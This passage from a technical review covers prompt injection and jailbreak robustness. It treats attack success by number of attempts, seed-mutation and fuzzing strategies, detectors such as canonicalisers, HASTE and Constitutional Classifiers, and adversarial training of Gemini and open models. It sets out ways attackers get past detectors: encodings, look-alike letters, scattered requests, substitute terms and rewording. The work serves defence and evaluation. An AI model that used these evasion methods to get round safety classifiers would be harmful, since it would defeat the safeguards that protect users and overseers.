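The chance of at least one success is about 5% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 10,000. A developer who stops at 100 will probably see no successes, even though an attacker who can send 1,000 emails has a fair chance of one.

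Real attempts are rarely independent, and the true figure can be far lower. If the payload works 5% of the time on ten of 1,000 tasks and never on the other 990, the average is again 0.05% per attempt. But after 1,000 attempts on each task, the attacker has broken only those ten, which is 1% of tasks instead of 39%. Any variation in success rates between tasks lowers the figure, because further attempts on a task are wasted once one has succeeded. In the extreme case, sending identical text 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer achieves no more than sending it once.

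The true figure can also be far higher, because attackers learn. If the success rate starts at 0.05% and doubles after every 200 attempts, the chance of a success within 1,000 rises to about 96%. Results from Kurakin and colleagues fit this pattern. If every attempt by their swarm on Gemini 4 Argon had been independent and equally likely to succeed, breaking 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts would imply breaking about 26% after 320. The swarm reached 34%, although with 100 scenarios some of the difference could be chance. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where the strongest attacker broke 65% of scenarios when it started each one without stored strategies and 95% when it could save strategies that had worked and reuse them in later scenarios.

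Differences between requests also explain the power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that each request can follow the independent-attempts formula while the average over requests does not. Easy requests are broken quickly, and after that, progress depends on how many requests have tiny success rates. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If its two parameters are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the learning rate above), the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ when $N$ is large.

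The paper tests its method on simulated data with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, which gives an average success rate of 9.1% per attempt. With those values, an attacker breaks 41% of requests within 10 attempts, 74% within 100 and 89% within 1,000. If every request had the same 9.1% rate, the attacker would break 61% within 10 attempts and practically all within 100.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the power law holds exactly. In tests on five small open LLMs, mostly with random noise added to the embeddings, the exponent drifted as $N$ grew. Biroli's model has fewer extremely resistant requests than a power law requires, so at large $N$ the unbroken share falls faster than a fixed exponent predicts. If that is right, a developer who extrapolates from a small test will underestimate how many requests a larger attack would break. It would also fit the forecasts by Hughes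 and colleagues that came out too low.

### What current models show by attempt count

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, now break down prompt injection results by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for late 2025 from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column below shows the results we would expect if attempts were independent and all had the same chance of success.

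| Attempts | Reported success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Independent attempts at 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The simple formula is nearly right for up to ten attempts but badly wrong at 100. This is probably because some test cases are very resistant to this set of attacks, though the three figures alone cannot prove it.

An attacker's success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts, so an average across settings would be misleading. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

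Later models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model up to then on an external injection benchmark.

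These low figures depend on the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *AUTOPI* that when Anthropic and Google use Gray Swan's benchmark, they run a static test, replaying a fixed set of attacks from a public competition. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models fail on less than 1% of such replays, but their swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in a third of its scenarios. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, because the scenarios differ and a model may guard less carefully against harmless tool calls.

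Against weak models, extra attempts add little because the first few are enough. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested open-weight models with an injection that worked about half the time. Varied attempts behaved almost independently, and the estimated chance that at least one of ten would succeed was 99.6%, compared with 93.6% for resending one identical prompt ten times. A different kind of wording worked only 4% of the time, so even ten independent attempts with it would succeed less often than a single attempt with the better wording.

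### Why more variants of one seed stop helping

Suppose a payload is disguised as an error message, and the model has learned to ignore instructions in error messages. Variants that change only the spacing, the capitals or a few words keep the same disguise, so they all tend to fail together. If the disguise works, many of them will succeed together, and the developer will learn hardly anything new from the fiftieth success.

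Damianakis and Psounis measured this on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model acting as an agent in 949 scenarios. They used a published classification of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 finer types. One strategy repeatedly reworked a single well-made seed. The other wrote a payload for each of the 132 types and reworked those that failed. Both had up to 529 attempts per scenario and stopped at the first success.

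| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked by attempt 100 | Techniques that worked by attempt 529 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework one seed | 67.0% | 20 | 20 |
| Try every type, then rework | 42.9% | 24 | 31 |

Reworking the good seed succeeded in more scenarios, but it found no new techniques after attempt 100, and 99% of its successes used a technique from the seed. The broad strategy succeeded less often but kept finding new techniques. Its technique count is, if anything, too low, because stopping at the first success left later types untried in many scenarios. However, the researchers used the same classification to guide the search and to score it, which favours the broad strategy. They partly addressed this by labelling successful payloads from their text alone, not from the technique the attacker had intended.

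A weak seed has neither advantage. On a second benchmark of 41 scenarios, the same seed broke none when unchanged. Reworking it broke 12, and the broad strategy broke 14. Neither strategy gains much against a robust target. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the unchanged seed broke 4 of 97 scenarios, and up to 528 further attempts on each of the remaining 93 broke only two more.

Each new success also takes more queries. TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 196 of 200 questions against GPT-4o, using about 20 queries for each. In a separate run with five times the budget, it succeeded on all 200, and the extra four took roughly 470 queries each. With the same increase in budget, GPTFuzzer's extra successes took nearly 200 queries each, compared with about 73 at first. In the tests on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, attackers that rewrote their prompts usually succeeded within one or two rewrites or not at all. HASTE,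 a system that retrains detectors on mutated attacks, also plateaued early.

As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, point out, a best-of-$N$ result means something only if the attempts really differ.

### Setting a test budget

When a developer is collecting training attacks, it makes sense to cap the attempts on each seed and use the rest on new seeds and techniques. The results on Qwen3.6-35B suggest a cap of around 100 attempts, but other models will differ, so it is safer to track how many new techniques each further batch yields. TurboFuzzLLM's early exit applies the same idea to individual templates.

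To estimate risk before release, the developer needs many attempts on the same cases. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a run of 1,000 failures happens about 5% of the time at that rate. For a payload that works 0.05% of the time, the developer needs around 6,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Fitting a curve to a smaller test can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. But according to the paper that proposes the beta distribution, the fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one test procedure, and may not hold for another.

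Running this many attempts is practical for small models. The broad strategy on Qwen3.6-35B made 305,400 agent runs in 96 hours of GPU time. But the number of attempts is a poor measure of the compute an attack needs. PIMiner, an attacker that builds a library of strategies beforehand, used about 24 times as much compute per attempt. With the same total compute, it could make only 32 attempts per scenario but broke 57.3% of scenarios, while the broad strategy made 529 attempts per scenario and broke 42.9%. PIMiner had an advantage because it had built its library on the same benchmark and target. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning also use much of their compute before the first attempt.

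The attempt budget should also match what a real attacker could do. Damianakis and Psounis tell their attacker the user's task and let it fail hundreds of times, whereas someone sending hostile emails rarely knows the task and risks detection with every failure. A developer who blocks senders after ten suspicious messages has good reason to measure the success rate within ten attempts, provided the attacker can't open new accounts or practise on a copy of the agent.

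Extra attempts cannot make up for a weak attacker. If Kurakin and colleagues had tested Gemini 4 Argon using only the three weaker Gemini models as attackers, they would have reported a success rate of zero after as many as 150 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

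## Detectors: undoing mutations and retraining on them

A developer whose detector misses a mutated payload can either undo the mutation before the detector classifies the text, or retrain the detector on mutants and run it on the text as received. Undoing a mutation takes few resources and sometimes recovers the original text exactly, but it works only on mutations that a program can recognise and reverse. Retraining has no such limit in principle, but it can also make the detector more or less accurate on harmless text.

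### Restoring the original text

A canonicaliser is a program that rewrites different spellings of the same text into one standard form. Call it $c$, and suppose it completely reverses a mutation $m$, such as the swap of a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one. Then

$$c(m(x)) = c(x), \quad\text{so}\quad D(c(m(x))) = D(c(x)).$$

The detector $D$ gives the mutant the same score as the original, even if nobody trained it on that mutation. If the detector misses the original, the canonicaliser doesn't help.

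Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a canonicaliser for a small Polish detector, which has 124 million parameters and gives each text a verdict on each of five categories of harm, such as hate or crime. The canonicaliser replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, rejoins words written with spaces between the letters, shortens runs of a repeated letter and turns digits that stand for letters back into letters, so that "g4rden" becomes "garden". It leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone, because changing every 4 to an "a" would corrupt a phone number.

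To test it, they altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and measured the share of verdicts that changed.

| Alteration | Flips without canonicaliser | Flips with canonicaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |
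| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The canonicaliser doesn't try to restore accents, because the original is often impossible to recover. In Polish, "sad" is an orchard and "sąd" is a court, so "sad" could mean either when the writer leaves out accents. The heavy combination remained the hardest case, perhaps because one alteration can stop the rule for reversing another from matching.

The detector had already been trained on three of the alterations: look-alike letters, digits for letters and missing accents. Without the canonicaliser, these flipped between 2.6% and 7.1% of verdicts, while inserted spaces and repeated letters flipped 10.0% and 14.6%. Training probably helped, although the alterations may also differ in severity. For look-alike letters, the canonicaliser removed flips that remained after training.

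Górski and colleagues wrote both the alterations and the rules that reverse them, and they call the test "a partly closed loop". An attacker could choose a substitution that the rules don't cover. Flips also measure only whether a verdict is stable, not whether it is right. A detector that flags everything would never flip, and this one, at the same thresholds, flagged 85.5% of the acceptable texts in one Polish benchmark of moderation decisions. All 520 test prompts were harmful, so the test couldn't show what the canonicaliser does to harmless text. Some of its rules would not suit other languages. Turning Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble ordinary Russian, and the Russian and English detector by Oblakov and colleagues has no such step.

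### Counting characters per token

Another approach detects encoded text without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the fact that tokenisers split unusual strings into many short tokens, as they did with "garden" when one letter was Cyrillic. Its method, CPT-Filtering, divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is below a threshold.

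In one example, a 613-character passage from a famous speech takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92 characters per token, so the filter passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each: binary, Base64, Caesar cipher, reversed text and text with digits substituted for letters. With four tokenisers, its accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.8% for every encoding. The filter needs almost no extra computation, since the model has to tokenise its input anyway.

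They chose each threshold on the same prompts they scored, which probably inflated the results very little because they were tuning a single number on so many prompts. A more serious concern is that all the harmless texts were English prompts. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, and the filter worked much less well on them. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which splits many non-Latin characters into several tokens. Decoded one by one, those tokens are longer in total than the original text, so the filter can recognise such text and treat it separately. They don't address encoded Chinese or Arabic. Source code and part numbers might also fall below the threshold, so a developer would need to check them before using the filter in an agent.

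Averages also hide short encoded passages. If an email has 4,000 characters of normal text and 100 characters of cipher, its average is still about 4.7 characters per token. To find such passages, Zychlinski and Kainan apply the threshold to a sliding window of, say, five tokens. They give an example of this but no false positive rate. A long email contains hundreds of windows, and an unusual surname or an abbreviation could push any of them below the threshold.

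The filter detects text with an unusual form, whether or not it is harmful. Emails often contain harmless encoded data, so it may be better to decode text with a low count and judge the result. Neither this filter nor a canonicaliser helps with paraphrased payloads, so the detector itself has to improve to catch those.

### HASTE: retraining on missed attacks

Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, built a hardening loop for detectors at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They started with about 4,500 attack prompts from public and internal sources, held out 1,000 for the final test and used the other 3,500 as seeds. Each prompt had a label for its technique: role play, obfuscation, objective manipulation (presenting a harmful goal as a harmless one) or other.

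In each round, GPT-4o read five examples and wrote a new attack based on them, repeating this until a run had 500 attacks. GPT-4o also answered each attack as the target, and a judge model scored the exchange from 1 to 10 for maliciousness. In the first round, 65% of the generated prompts scored 1, which means the attack probably failed. The paper gives the cut-off for removing prompts as 2 in one place and 1 in another. A cut-off of 1 would remove nothing, so it is unclear how many of these prompts the researchers removed.

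The next step used three kinds of fuzzing. Semantic fuzzing paraphrased the prompt with a small language model. Syntactic fuzzing randomly changed capitalization, spacing and punctuation, with a mutation rate of 5%. Format fuzzing wrapped the prompt in a structure such as Markdown or YAML. The judge scored prompts before this step, so the loop didn't check whether a fuzzed attack still worked.

The researchers then added an equal number of harmless prompts from a pool of about 40,000. In settings with fuzzing, they fuzzed the harmless prompts too, so the detector could not learn to treat odd formatting as a sign of attack. The detector was an open model from ProtectAI, an earlier version of the one Liu tested on agent outputs. Attacks that it missed, called hard negatives, became examples for GPT-4o in the next round. The most aggressive settings used missed attacks for all five examples,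 while the mixed settings used three original seeds and two missed attacks. After rounds 5 and 10, the researchers retrained the detector on the collected prompts and tested it on the held-out set.

The two middle columns below give the original detector's accuracy on newly generated prompts, so a low number means the loop found prompts that the detector misclassifies. The last two columns give the retrained detector's accuracy on the held-out set, where the original detector scored 82.1%.

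| Examples for new attacks | Fuzzing | Original detector, round 1 | Original detector, round 10 | Retrained after round 5 | Retrained after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | None | 95.7% | 93.5% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| Seeds only | Semantic | 67.4% | 66.2% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Missed attacks only | None | 58.6% | 55.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Missed attacks only | Semantic | 37.0% | 31.8% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
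| Missed attacks only | All three | 61.0% | 61.4% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Mixed | All three | 71.3% | 70.5% | 93.7% | 94.4% |

The original detector's accuracy was 95.9% before the first round. Most of the drop in accuracy came in round 1, and nine more rounds added little, which is consistent with variants of one seed ceasing to produce new successes. Paraphrasing alone made prompts more confusing than combining all three kinds of fuzzing. Chen and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the syntactic and format changes may counteract the paraphrasing.

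The retrained detector performed almost equally well however confusing its training prompts were. After round 10, every setting scored between 92.8% and 94.4%, including the plain one, which used neither fuzzing nor missed attacks. Settings that mined missed attacks improved faster, reaching about 93% by round 5, when the plain setting was still at 81.1%. But semantic fuzzing without mining was just as fast.

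Chen and colleagues suspect that their held-out test is too easy to show the benefit of harder training prompts, and they call for more difficult tests. They may be right, but the results would look the same if harder prompts had no additional benefit. In arguing for deeper robustness, they also compare an accuracy of about 31% on generated prompts with a held-out accuracy of 93.96%, but the first figure comes from mining with semantic fuzzing and the second from mining alone.

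### Where HASTE's gain came from

In Chen and colleagues' held-out results, the original detector caught 92.8% to 97.6% of attacks, depending on the technique, but passed only 70.4% of harmless prompts. After retraining at round 5 in the mixed setting, it passed 90.3% of harmless prompts. Detection rose by 6.2 percentage points for obfuscation and by 1.3 points or less for the other techniques.

The overall scores imply that roughly half of the held-out prompts were harmless. The 19.9-point improvement on those prompts accounts for about 10 of the 10.7 points gained in overall accuracy in this setting. So nearly all of the gain came from fewer false positives, not from catching more attacks. Fewer false positives are still useful to anyone who runs the detector.

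The difference is much larger on a fuzzed version of the held-out set. The table shows the share of each type of text that the detector classified correctly, again after retraining at round 5.

| Type of text | Original detector | Missed attacks only, no fuzzing | Missed attacks only, all fuzzing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 27.6% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Obfuscation | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.9% | 90.7% |
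| Objective manipulation | 97.3% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 91.3% |
| Other attacks | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 81.9% |
| Role play | 98.4% | 92.2% | 94.5% | 88.2% |

The original detector flagged 72% of fuzzed harmless text, so its high detection rates on fuzzed attacks are little evidence that it could tell attacks from harmless text. Retraining removed most of these false positives but lowered detection of several techniques, by as much as 10.2 points in the mixed setting. Most developers would still prefer the retrained detector, even though it misses 18% of fuzzed attacks in the "other" category, compared with 8% for the original.

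The gain on harmless text was 62.1 points with or without fuzzing the training data. But fuzzing seems to have preserved some detection, since the detector trained with all three kinds caught 4 points more of the "other" attacks and 2.3 points more of the role-play attacks.

These breakdowns probably contain an error. In the mixed setting, the rows with and without fuzzing are identical for all five types of text, on both the plain and the fuzzed test. The rows for the two settings that used only missed attacks are also identical on the plain test. Yet the overall accuracies of detectors with matching rows differ by up to 0.9 points, so some rows are probably copies. The broad pattern appears in every mined setting, but small differences between settings may not be real.

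False positives may also account for much of the original detector's poor accuracy on generated prompts. On the fuzzed held-out set, it caught over 90% of attacks but averaged only about 62% accuracy across harmful and harmless text, so false positives alone could explain accuracies of 60–70%.

It cannot explain the fall to 31.8%. The generated test data are half attacks and half harmless prompts, so accuracy is the average of the share $a$ of attacks caught and the share $h$ of harmless prompts passed:

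$$\frac{a+h}{2} = 0.318, \quad\text{so}\quad a + h \approx 0.635.$$

The detector caught at most 63.5% of attacks, and it could have caught that many only if it flagged every harmless prompt, which would make $h$ zero. It therefore missed at least 36% of attacks and, by the same arithmetic, flagged at least 36% of harmless prompts. Overall accuracy fell by about 64 points. The abstract calls this a reduction of about 64% in "malicious prompt detection", but detection could have fallen by less or more. Some of the misses may have been correct verdicts, because a paraphrase can remove the attack from a prompt and the loop did not check for that.

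### False positives from training on altered text

If most of the altered texts in training are attacks, a detector can learn to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of attack and wrongly flag harmless text from people who type carelessly. To prevent this, Oblakov and colleagues, like the HASTE researchers, also altered harmless text, but their detector, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, still made more errors on altered requests.

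The rise in false positives is fairly measured on the 450 harmless requests that the researchers altered, of which the detector flagged 5.3% before alteration and 13.9% afterwards. Comparing the altered requests with all the unaltered ones exaggerates the rise, because these 450 were harder than most to begin with.

| Alteration | In training? | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
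|---|---|---|---|
| None, same requests | Yes | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Written in Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewording | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

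The detector missed informally rewritten requests far more often than any others. It wasn't trained on rewording, which is also the only alteration in the table that a program couldn't undo. Typing with the wrong keyboard layout is close to a fixed letter-for-letter code, so a canonicaliser might handle it better than training did, though it would still have to recognise when someone had used the wrong layout.

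Training on wrong-layout text did help. In an earlier version of the detector, leaving this alteration out of training raised the share of harmful wrong-layout requests it missed from 36% to 63%. Details of the mutation script also mattered. One early version missed 67.5% of these requests because its training and test scripts converted a few Cyrillic letters differently. After the researchers aligned the scripts and rebalanced the training data, the detector missed 12.5%, although other changes between the versions may have contributed.

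The rebalancing reduced the share of harmless wrong-layout requests the detector flagged from 35.8% to 26.2%, but raised the share of harmful ones it missed from 6.1% to 12.5%. The researchers tried six more rounds of added data. One round, aimed at excessive flagging, cut false positives on a difficult public benchmark from 61% to 20%, but raised misses on altered harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%, so they didn't adopt it. No mix of data they tried reduced both kinds of error. All these experiments used models of the same small size, so they can't show whether the data or the model size was responsible.

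A larger model does not always make a better detector. The researchers considered using a 32-billion-parameter model as a teacher, whose verdicts the small detector would learn to copy. On a sample of harmless wrong-layout text, the teacher wrongly flagged 83% and the small detector 25%.

The detector also reacted to the style of attacks, even when the text had no altered characters. On a test set held back until the end, it flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies, many of which continued the role play from a jailbreak attempt. It missed only 9% of the attack requests in the same set.

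Some of its best scores are unreliable for another reason. It caught 99.9% of Russian prompt injections, but at least 27% of that test set overlapped with its training data, and the researchers warn against treating the score as independent evidence. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 items in one Polish benchmark were in their training data, and excluded it from their tests. Both groups checked for overlap after training. A developer who collects attacks from public sources and then tests on public benchmarks needs to do the same.

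### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested mutation-trained detectors on a much larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two detectors that run alongside Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores Claude's answer after every token and can stop it midway.

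The training data start from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which content the detectors should permit, such as ordinary school chemistry, and which they should block. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Software then creates variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these methods. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques. The researchers add harmless text from other sources to limit false positives.

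The researchers tested a prototype in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden field. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty on these classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

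The prototype was robust, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller detectors, more permitted topics and more kinds of mutation in training. On 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

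To test this version, the researchers set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used only techniques and text changes absent from the training mutations. Claude blocked 14% of the attempts in their evaluation without the detectors and over 95% with them. This is strong evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but the attacks were automated and assembled beforehand. Human attackers had spent thousands of hours on a different version, while the 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on this one, so neither version had shown both strengths.

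Sharma and colleagues also varied the training data while holding the false positive rate fixed. Detection generally improved as they added more kinds of mutation, and also improved with more data and larger detectors. This is more direct evidence that mutation helps than HASTE provides, because with a fixed false positive rate a detector can't improve its score simply by flagging more inputs.

Among the attackers who came closest in the bug bounty, some reworded requests until they sounded harmless, and others drew out very long answers that collected points from the automatic grader. Neither method relied on odd characters. The grader could still receive disguised text, so in the automated tests an LLM first decoded answers written in Base64 or similar codes into plain English.

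### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses of the first system. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material and have the model put it together. They could also have the model answer in substitute terms, so the answer looked harmless to a detector that could not see the question.

Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test without any disguise, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance even less.

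Their main remedy was to give one detector both the prompt and the answer, which they call an exchange classifier. It needed no special training, since they just gave the existing prompt detector the answer as well. The improvement therefore came from context, although the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the answer detector it replaced.

Reading everything with a larger model takes more compute, so they added a cascade. A lightweight detector reads all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. The first detector can tolerate many false positives because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, it is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because Claude has already produced those numbers. It may also help with disguised requests that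 Claude can decode but a separate detector can't, since Claude's internal state may reflect the decoded meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers test each system with eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Compute, first generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
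|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and clear, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. If the final system had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the cascade, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. At the first generation's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Participants in the cascade's bug bounty found none either, but expert attackers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

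Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the first system refused only 0.073%, so the improvement on the same measure is far smaller. An average over all traffic also hides how refusals affect people who ask about chemistry or biology, because most people never do. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other detectors did.

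Anthropic chose separate detectors partly because of early experiments in which Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself on successful attacks. The resistance the model learned did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code.

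## Training the model against an attacker that learns alongside it

Resistance learned from one collection of attacks can fail to carry over to others, partly because the collection is small, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). A model can quickly learn the particular patterns in a small set and remain vulnerable to an attacker who changes tactics. The alternative is to generate attacks during training against the current version of the model. This takes far more computation, which much of the earlier work tried to avoid or reduce.

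### Earlier recipes and their cost

StruQ, a defence against prompt injection published by University of California, Berkeley, researchers in 2024, puts reserved markers between the user's instruction and the data. A filter deletes any copies of those markers from the data. StruQ also fine-tunes the model on ordinary instructions and answers. In some examples, simple templates add a second instruction to the data but the correct answer stays the same, so the model learns to follow only the user's instruction.

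SecAlign, a successor from Berkeley and Meta, pairs each injected input with two answers, one that follows the user's request and one that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more probable relative to the second, so the model also learns what to avoid. Neither method searches for attacks, so the training data is easy to produce but simple. Stronger attacks later defeated both StruQ and Meta's own version of SecAlign.

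Circuit breakers, a 2024 defence against jailbreaks, need no search either. Their developers collected harmful and harmless texts and trained on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. If $h_0$ is a hidden state in the original model and $h_\theta$ the same state in the model under training, the loss is roughly

$$L = c_1\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_{harm}),\, h_0(x_{harm}))\big) + c_2\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{ok}) - h_0(x_{ok})\rVert.$$

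The cosine measures how closely two states point in the same direction. The first term reaches zero when the new state for a harmful text $x_{harm}$ is at right angles to the old one, which disrupts the model's ability to continue that text. The second term penalises any change on a harmless text $x_{ok}$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two terms. The developers reasoned that they would not need a list of attacks, because a jailbreak has to produce a harmful internal state however the attacker words it, but later attackers got past this defence too.

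R2D2, which came with HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of jailbreaks, generated attacks during training. It used GCG, which swaps tokens in a suffix until a harmful answer becomes likely. A typical GCG run takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 candidates for a single prompt. Repeating that after every model update would be impractical, so R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes and improves a few of them by a few steps before each update. Old suffixes are good starting points because the model changes little between updates. But every attack in the pool is the same kind of suffix, which may be why an attacker that rewrote the whole prompt still succeeded on most questions in the scores that Goel and colleagues collected.

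Other researchers avoided the token search by shifting the embeddings, where a few gradient steps can replace testing thousands of candidates. Latent adversarial training instead shifts hidden states deeper in the model. In both methods, the shifted values may not correspond to any real text.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these defences on small open models. Latent adversarial training removed nearly all harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 92.4%. Circuit breakers preserved the abilities of Qwen2.5-7B but only reduced its rate of harmful answers to disguised requests from 30.3% to 29.7%. Both defences were baselines for the paper's own method, and other settings might have given better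 results.

### How Google hardened Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind's training of Gemini 2.5 falls between training on a fixed set of attacks and training against an attacker that learns alongside the model. Shi and colleagues used automated search to find payloads that worked, then fine-tuned the model on them.

They first generated conversations with a wide range of tools, histories and private data. They then searched for payloads with three methods: the tree search TAP, an actor-critic method that also writes in natural language, and a beam search that builds suffixes out of random-looking tokens. Another generator used the results as seeds to produce many thousands of successful payloads.

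Fine-tuning also requires a correct response to each attack. The researchers generated these responses by adding a warning to the prompt against revealing private information. They kept only those in which the model ignored the payload and carried out the user's request. Because the model wrote these responses itself, training on them was less likely to disturb its ordinary behaviour. Google also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts and needs no example responses.

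The training attacks used the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates for payloads that the researchers optimised against each model separately.

| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
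| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, which Shi and colleagues report as a reduction of about 47%. Resistance to random-looking suffixes carried over fully to the calendar tool, but resistance to the tree search hardly did. The two models differ in more than this training, though, and Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably made the natural-language attacks harder to suppress.

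Testing only with old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. The researchers replayed 1,799 prompts that involved five tools absent from the training and carried payloads optimised against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

Adding the warning to the prompt cut the tree search's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the same warning had already limited it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the warning accounted for most of the protection in this scenario. Developers can't always use it, because some users want the agent to share private information with people they trust.

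### Rewards for an attacker and a defender

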